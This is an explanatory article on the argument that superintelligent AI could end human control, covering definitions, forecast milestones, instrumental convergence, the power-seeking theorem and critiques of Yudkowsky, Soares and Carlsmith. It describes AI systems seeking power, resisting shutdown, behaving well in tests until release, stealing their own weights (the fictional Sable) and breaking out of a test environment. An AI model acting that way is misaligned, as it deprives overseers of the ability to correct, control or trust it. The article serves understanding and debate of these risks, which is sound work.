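# Superintelligent AI as a Catastrophic Risk: The Argument, the Distance from Present Systems and the Dispute over Timing

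## What superintelligence, loss of control and timelines mean

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. No such system exists as of December 2026, though several companies want to build one. Many AI researchers, including the heads of some of those companies, have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A common worry is that people would lose control of the future to machines they could no longer correct or switch off. Critics doubt the danger, the timing or both. Informed estimates of when superintelligence will arrive range from 2027 to never.

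Part of that spread reflects real disagreement about evidence. The rest comes from people using the same words for different things.

### The definition and its three forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that could prove any theorem but could not negotiate would not qualify. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on (a digital computer, a network of them, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it has subjective experience, so a superintelligence need not be sentient. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do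 worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom separated three forms that such an intellect could take:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, set the bar at performance that vastly outstrips any existing cognitive system across many very general domains, so an ordinary large company still does not count.
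- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The forms suit different jobs. A person who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all of them could do the same things.

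Speed and numbers are the easier part of superintelligence for software. A company that owned a program as good as one excellent researcher could run thousands of copies of it, and electronic components can switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. It is less clear how much the extra copies would achieve, since many good minds do not automatically amount to one much better mind. One commenter on the reading guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries.

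### How developers make present models

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or more of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train a network on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This stage supplies most of its knowledge and its fluency. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Most of this practice uses verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a computer can check automatically, such as writing code that passes tests or proving a theorem. Companies began to scale up reinforcement learning steeply in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), thought this a plausible reason why AI had improved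 faster since then. (The project is a forecasting group, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.)

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is a research problem because programmers do not write a model's skills or habits by hand. Developers can reward the behaviour they want, but they cannot simply read the finished weights to see what goals the model has learned.

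A model on its own only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out the actions specified in that output, such as running a program, opening a web page or editing a file. The software feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next action, and the loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. Many agents can run at once and pass work to one another.

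Two measures of such systems recur in the debate. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into one score.

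### Milestones on the way

Because "human-level AI" is vague, the AI Futures Project divided the path to superintelligence into stages, whose definitions it has reworded over time. The definition of the automated coder below follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and that of the superhuman AI researcher follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

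| Milestone | What the system can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI company | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All AI research | The company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
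| Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

A SAR differs from an automated coder in having research taste, the project's name for skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. An automated coder helps a company carry out its ideas faster, and a SAR also comes up with the ideas. Forecasters track progress towards both using uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an automated coder would correspond to a coding uplift of about 20. An uplift of 2 for every engineer would not double the speed of AI progress as a whole, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. Lifland and colleagues stressed that speeding up overall progress by a given factor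 is a much bigger change than speeding up labour by the same factor.

The test for superintelligence looks stranger than the others, and the arithmetic behind it is worth a moment. The project measures ability in standard deviations above the median person trained for a task. Writing *s* for that measure, a system qualifies when

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)].

If the best human stands 4 standard deviations above the median, superintelligence begins at 12. No real population contains anyone that far above the median, so the figure defines "much" precisely but provides no practical way to measure it. The project applies the same formula to research alone to define a further stage, the superintelligent AI researcher, which it places between SAR and TED-AI.

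The order of the stages is reasonable, but the spacing between them is a guess. The project described its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, and a system could conceivably take over AI research while remaining mediocre at law or sales. The TED-AI test also covers only work that people can do remotely, which excludes plumbing and surgery.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed place in this sequence. The term usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. That is a somewhat lower standard than TED-AI, which has to match the top experts at virtually everything, and it could be reached before or after a SAR. Because other definitions set different standards, the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term. Wording can also greatly affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for unaided machines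 outperforming humans at every possible task was 69 years earlier than the median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, although the two questions sound similar.

"Superintelligence" has the same problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses it for systems that would count as a SAR or a TED-AI in an AI Futures Project forecast. So when *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses superintelligence arriving in a given year, it refers to a milestone that is easier to reach than the one in the last row of the table.

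### Catastrophe and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is a danger of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. A catastrophe that killed a billion people might not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe could also begin without mass death, with people living comfortably, at least for a time, under a system whose course they could not change.

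Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape what happens. It differs from misuse, where the AI does what someone wants and the problem is that person's intentions. The argument that superintelligence would cause loss of control draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

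In public debate, "loss of control" also covers milder events. In September 2026, after AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the head of the Future of Life Institute declared in *Statement* that the companies had "already lost control of their products" (Aguirre, 2026). The break-in was a serious failure of containment, but it would amount to loss of control in the strong sense only if nobody could shut such agents down or retrain and replace the model behind them. The same week, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They insisted that AI stay under human direction, oversight and control, and asked for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They did not define control,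 so a government could read the demand as anything from a working off switch to human approval of each important decision.

### Which date a timeline refers to

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution rather than a single year. In August 2026, for example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the arrival of the automated coder a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070, a range he has since shortened. Reporting only the 2030 median would omit the 10% chance he gave to a wait of more than four decades. His forecast also assumed that developers would move as fast as the technology allowed, so a delay caused by a deliberate pause would not prove him wrong.

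Two forecasters who share a definition can still be predicting the dates of different events. Mowshowitz lists six, from the creation of a system with particular abilities to the death of every human. Most arguments about timing concern three of them: when a system exists, when it changes the physical world, and when we reach what he calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

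Superintelligence could exist long before its effects are widespread. The philosopher Dan Williams points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) treats rapid self-improvement, the arrival of superintelligence and the transformation of the world as separate developments, each with its own speed. A person can accept that superintelligence is near and still expect factories, hospitals and courts to change slowly.

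The point of no return is harder to place. Mowshowitz expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually, with no single decisive moment, and he lists a visible AI takeover as a separate event. The point could therefore pass while daily life still looked normal. If governments and companies handed research, finance and defence to AI systems piece by piece, they might be able to undo any one step for years after they had lost the ability to undo them all. So even if a forecast of slow economic change is correct, people may not have plenty of time to react.

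### From Good's machine to a call for prohibition

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the central idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The term now covers any rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI.

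Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. A collection of his sayings at organism.earth ends the sentence there, but the fuller version, in a book excerpt on Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the same paper, Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, a step that the builders of today's models have largely skipped.

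Good's condition about docility became a main subject of Bostrom's 2014 book, which brought the problem of controlling a superintelligence to a wide audience. On 30 May 2023 the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, in signing a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention superintelligence. It also gives no mechanism, probability or date, which probably helped so varied a group to agree on it.

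The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside people as politically different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, but the institute's lists of prominent names do not include the chief executives who backed the 2023 sentence.

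The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". This definition is looser than Bostrom's because it covers most tasks rather than practically all of them, and any margin is enough. A system slightly better than the top experts at most cognitive work would fall under the prohibition while still far short of the last milestone in the table.

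## The case that superintelligence would end human control

Writers divide up the argument that superintelligence would end human control in different ways, but most versions come down to six claims:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. High intelligence does not by itself give a system good goals.
3. Training may give a system a goal that its developers did not intend.
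4. For most goals, gaining power and avoiding shutdown are useful steps.
5. A system far more capable than people could take power from them.
6. People might be unable to reverse the loss once it had begun.

None of these claims requires the system to hate anyone or feel anything. Several are only about what might happen, so a person can accept all six and still think the danger is small. The dispute is mostly about how strongly to believe each one.

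### Systems that pursue goals

A program can pursue a goal without desiring anything in the emotional sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrate this with the chess program Stockfish in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the passage where they describe this as "wanting" to win, by which they mean only that Stockfish behaves as if it wanted to.

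Most technology works without anything we would call desire, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks it fair to ask why smarter technology should be different. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took seriously the similar possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the valuable work, leaving companies little reason to build systems that plan. That looked more likely in 2021 than it does now, because companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

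### Intelligence does not settle goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thought such a goal would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values.

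Bostrom argued that a system could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths, even if those truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them. He was answering the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. As the program becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing, but it does not start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

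Bostrom allowed for some exceptions (a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long). He also stressed that the thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. Carlsmith adds a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers, that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. The thesis therefore removes one reason for complacency, the hope that intelligence automatically brings wisdom, but it leaves open which goals real systems will have, since that depends largely on how developers train them.

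### How training could produce the wrong goal

Training can go wrong because developers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something close to it. Suppose a company trains a model to write research reports, using scores from human graders. Graders can tell whether a report is convincing more easily than whether it is true, so training will strengthen whatever makes reports convincing, which may include hiding the weak points. A more capable model would be better at finding ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted.

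A goal can also generalise wrongly even when the reward is exactly right. Developers might train a delivery robot in a town where every customer has a red door. Taking parcels to the customer and taking them to a red door would earn identical scores there, so training would not favour either goal. The difference would appear only when the company sent the robot to another town, where it might still navigate perfectly but deliver parcels to the wrong houses because it had learned to look for red doors.

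Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training normally produces goals its designers did not intend. Their analogy is evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream. They expect training for helpfulness to give a superintelligence equally strange tastes. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer to pause it, run tests and make changes. Clara Collier also points out, in *More Was Possible*, that today's most capable models learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots flatter users into dependency, it is easy to see why, since flattery keeps people using the product.

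Neither side of this exchange settles how a superintelligence would turn out. The evolution analogy makes unintended goals plausible, since selecting for an outcome is not the same as instilling a desire for it, but it does not show how often careful developers would produce such goals.

Developers also do not need a system that would never seek power improperly under any circumstances. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a system that would not do so in the circumstances it actually meets, which is easier to achieve because developers can limit what a system is able to do and where they use it. A system with a bad goal could still pass their tests by behaving well until release. Carlsmith calls this a fairly specific behaviour, because the system would have to care about what happens after the test, stand to gain from release and escape detection. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential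 Risk from AI*, a 2023 review built partly on Carlsmith's premises, adds that the system must know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use.

### Why different goals call for similar means

The claim that even a strange goal about sand would be harmful goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems were likely to show certain "basic drives". By this, Bostrom recounts, he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

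Bostrom's own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals:

- Survival, because a system that still exists next year can work towards its goal next year.
- Keeping its present goal, because a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one.
- Better reasoning, which usually leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, which gets more out of the same inputs.
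- Resources, such as energy, matter and computing power, which are useful for almost any project.

Even a small goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, for as long as it had no better use for those resources. People would matter to such an agent because they might switch it off and because they own things it could use.

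He attached several qualifications. An agent might change its own goals to win a trading partner's trust. It might decide against learning more when it can get reliable expert advice. It might not bother to expand if its technology were poor or if rivals had already taken the available resources. Unlimited expansion makes most sense for a superintelligence without serious rivals, and a world of many competing systems could look quite different. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also dispute one item on the list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

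A more general problem is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says a billionaire's fortune might help him achieve his ends, but he won't seek one because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, likewise argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. To predict what a superintelligence would do, we need to know the drawbacks of an action and the alternatives to it, as well as its benefits.

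### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves among states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

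A small example shows the idea. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters the state "off" and stays there for good. If it goes right, it can choose between two other permanent states, A and B. It maximises its average reward in the long run, so only the final state matters. Now distribute the rewards 1, 2 and 3 among off, A and B in every possible order. There are six orders:

- In two of them, "off" has the highest reward, and going left is optimal.
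- In the other four, A or B has the highest reward, and going right is optimal.

Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in two thirds of the cases, although nobody designed the agent to preserve itself. If 99 permanent states lay to the right, the share would be 99%.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state from which the agent can choose A or B has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

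Their general result compares the two sides of such a fork. Suppose the permanent options on one side include a copy of those on the other. Then, across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, the side with more options is optimal at least as often as the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts.

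The theorem is correct but narrower than its title suggests. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, regardless of which ones a developer would choose, and developers try to choose good ones. The agents in the theorem also choose perfectly in a finite world that they can fully observe, which real trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. They also did not establish when an agent disadvantages others by keeping its options open. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the mathematics to imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them towards different outcomes. Its prediction for trained systems still applies only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on, and the delivery robot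 shows how they can fail to do so.

Gallow reaches a less alarming conclusion by changing what the agent can care about. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly drawn desires. These desires give a score to each complete way the world could go, and the random draw doesn't favor any world over another. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring her more resources. This differs from the result in the fork example partly because the agent there cared only about where it ended up, while Sia can also care about how she gets there. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to seize more computers. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, and building an empire first would delay that.

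Gallow did find biases in some choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. When she faces a series of decisions, she is also biased towards keeping her present desires and leaving herself more choices later. That last bias agrees with the fork example, but it differs from a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives. Other things being equal, a Sia who commits to a plan will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion may be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

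Random desires are a poor model for a commercial product because companies train systems to achieve particular outcomes, such as a working program or a profitable trade. For goals about outcomes, the fork is the better guide. But companies also reward systems for finishing promptly and staying within their instructions, which are preferences about how a system reaches an outcome. The mathematics counters the objection that fears of power-seeking project human instincts onto machines, but it cannot give the probability that a trained superintelligence would seek power. Gallow is right that estimating that probability will take empirical work.

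### Whether a system could take power

Software's advantages over brains include speed and easy copying. Carlsmith adds that copies of a system might coordinate and share information much better than human groups do. A system could keep backups of itself, and a biological weapon that killed people would not harm it. It might not need violence, since it could pay people to work for it, persuade or blackmail them, influence politics, or become rich by selling useful goods and services.

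People who find this convincing often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on us because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes from culture, technology and numbers as well as brains, so a newly built system would have to acquire much more than intelligence before it could control anything.

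Some of that would take time no matter how fast the system could think, because many kinds of science need laboratories and physical experiments, and most of the world's infrastructure is suited to human bodies. Kraus adds that a rogue system might have to contend with billions of other capable AI agents as well as people, and that cheap language models could monitor its messages for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to steer those other agents either, so the agents might cooperate and leave humanity out.

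This part of the argument is more persuasive the further the system surpasses human experts. A system slightly better than the best experts might well fail against alert opponents with good security. A full superintelligence would by definition be much better than the best humans at strategy, persuasion and engineering, and it is hard to be confident that any human precaution would hold against it for long.

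### Whether people could correct a first failure

People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, and Carlsmith thinks this could happen with AI too. AI systems might steal money or manipulate people on a large scale, and society might contain the damage, recall the products and pass new laws. High-profile nuclear accidents contributed to a steep fall in reactor construction in the United States, and a frightening enough AI failure could lead to bans that seem out of the question today.

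A capable AI system that sought power and had a goal that conflicted with ours would have a reason to stop people from repairing the damage it caused. Radioactive contamination from a damaged reactor is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. The AI system might also behave well for years after its release, until open resistance became worth the risk, and people would learn nothing about the danger from that good behavior.

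Carlsmith gives two other reasons why correction might fail. If AI systems did more of the work of improving AI, abilities could grow faster than people learned from mistakes. Competition could also prevent correction even if people understood the problem. If a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, careful companies fall behind careless ones unless governments make them all accept that disadvantage, which researchers call an alignment tax.

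Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test." Engineers can test a weak AI safely because it cannot kill them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those tests reveal little about the first system that could. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, where some faults appear only after the craft is too far away to repair.

This claim requires a sharp break between the last system people can safely study and the first one they cannot survive. Kraus finds no good reason in the book to expect such a break. If abilities increase in small steps, each generation of AI would resemble the one before, and developers could use what they had learned from it. They would still have to stop in time, and competition makes that difficult.

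### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the best-known strong form of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They avoid giving a date. They start from the premise that nobody can read a trained model's goals from its weights. They argue that training a system to succeed will make it "want" things its makers didn't intend, and that keeping people alive and happy is very unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve them.

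Three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to halt all work that could lead to superintelligence. Collier reports that under their plan, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

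Published criticism of the book has concentrated on how confidently it predicts extinction. Collier, who herself worries about superintelligence, thinks the book depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. The book barely defends that assumption. Without such a jump, she argues, people would get more than one attempt at alignment. Yudkowsky has denied that his arguments need a fast takeoff. Collier has the better case on this point, at least against near-certainty. Slow progress would not make anyone safe, but it would give developers chances to notice and repair failures, and anyone who confidently predicts extinction has to explain why developers would waste all of them.

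She also observes that MIRI's conclusion has stayed the same while AI has changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and he predicted that rapid self-improvement would distort a system's values. Now developers grow AI through training, and the book offers this as a reason to expect alien values. Both arguments could be sound, but the second cannot have been the original reason for MIRI's conclusion.

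Other reviewers object to how the book states its thesis. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* expresses some sympathy for the claim that superintelligence built by today's methods would kill everyone, but complains that Yudkowsky and Soares often omit the condition about methods. Better methods could make the unqualified claim false even if the qualified one is true. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The charge has some merit, because they define superintelligence as better than every human at almost every mental task, including plotting. But whether anyone could build such a system is still a factual question that a definition can't settle.

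Some defenders of the book retreat to a weaker claim. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes an exchange between one of them and the philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book. The defender says hardly anyone could be more than 90% confident that everything will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answers that the book does not argue for a 10% chance, and that he was not arguing against one. This is a fair reply about the book, but a 10% chance of ruin would still be an extraordinary risk for companies to impose on everyone.

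### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith tried to make such disagreements more precise by giving each step a probability, conditional on the earlier steps having come true. His steps concern systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. That is a much lower standard than superintelligence.

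| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
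| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Only the first number is about timing. For someone who is certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 and agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, the product rises to about 8%. Doubling either of the 40% figures would have a bigger effect, taking it to about 10%. So two people could agree completely about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree greatly about the danger. The steps are not entirely separate, though. If the systems came in five years instead of fifty, developers would have less time to learn how to make them safe, and some of the later probabilities should probably rise too.

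Carlsmith described his numbers as subjective and unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using low values for every step gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual steps. A change of mind about timing probably does not explain the increase, since setting the timing step to 100% would have raised his original estimate only to 8%.

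Multiplying many steps can also mislead. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower total. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Someone 95% sure of each of Carlsmith's six claims would end up at only 74%. Carlsmith tested for the problem with a three-step version and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this helped much because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. His total is a lower bound for another reason too, since it leaves out every catastrophe in which no AI seeks power.

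### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could steadily erode human influence over the systems on which societies run, until people had permanently lost it. This catastrophe would not require a hostile AI, a seizure of power or any single transformative advance.

The argument is easiest to follow in the economy and the state, where employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some bargaining power, even in countries where they cannot vote. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, each organisation has a good reason to replace its people, and one that refuses may lose out to its rivals. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, enough of these decisions could leave the most important institutions running with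 little human participation and less reason to serve human interests.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simple version of the argument, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live. A government could prevent this by taxing companies that use AI and paying everyone an income. But people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them, and they would live comfortably only as long as it kept paying them generously.

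Most objections to the takeover argument do not apply here. Gallow's doubts about what a randomly chosen mind would want are irrelevant, as is the question of whether a machine could win a war. The problem would remain even if each system were perfectly aligned with its owner.

The weak point is the assumption that people would let the process continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that in all of them AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Millions of people who were losing their incomes would probably protest, and many could still vote. Their chances of stopping the process would depend on how early they acted and whether countries could agree to slow down together. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination, comprehensive regulation and basic research that nobody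 has yet done. Their scenario could also begin well before superintelligence, with systems that are good enough for the job and cheaper than people.

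## Why the argument does not depend on sentience

Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, such as pleasure and pain. In films, a computer often becomes dangerous at the moment it "wakes up" and starts to resent its makers. The argument that superintelligence would end human control includes no such moment. It relies on three other properties of a system:

- It has a model of the world, meaning stored information from which it can predict what an action would lead to.
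- It plans, by comparing possible actions according to their predicted results.
- Its behaviour steadily favours some outcomes over others, so that when something blocks one route it takes another.

An engineer could test for all three without knowing whether the system felt anything.

### How a chess program pursues a goal

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had these properties on a very small scale. It stored the position of the pieces, worked through possible moves and replies, and scored the positions that could result. Suppose such a program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies can leave the program with a score of +3 or −5. After the second, they can leave it with +1 or 0. The program rates each move by the worst score the opponent can force, so it compares −5 with 0 and plays the second move. It needs only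 to compare numbers to avoid the threat, although a spectator might say that it saw the threat and wanted to stop it.

*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (MIRI, 2015) describes a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue steers and that can crush people. That person would care which outcomes the program brings about and how good it is at bringing them about, not whether it "really" plays chess. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom had in mind would be like Deep Blue, but with skill at arranging physical objects in general. The analogy is limited because programmers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, while a general planner would have to learn how the world works. Deep Blue makes it plausible that a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything, but it does not show that every kind of planning is possible without feeling.

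In his 2014 book Bostrom again kept his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He thought a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning mental states that are really about something, but he considered the question irrelevant to the book. MIRI quotes a reply to critics in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the main concern as "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

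One part of the argument requires self-knowledge, because a system that behaves well until release has to know what it is and whether someone is testing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes this ability, called situational awareness, from consciousness. Researchers look for it by checking whether a model can report facts about itself, recognise its present circumstances and adjust its actions to them. A model could do all of this without any inner experience.

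### When it is useful to ascribe goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, also used a chess computer to explain when it makes sense to talk about a machine's goals. He described three ways for an opponent to predict its next move:

- From the physical stance, the opponent traces what the electric currents in the machine will do. This would work in principle but would take far too long.
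- From the design stance, the opponent works through the program's instructions. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex even for their designers to do this.
- From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, works out the most rational move and expects the machine to play it.

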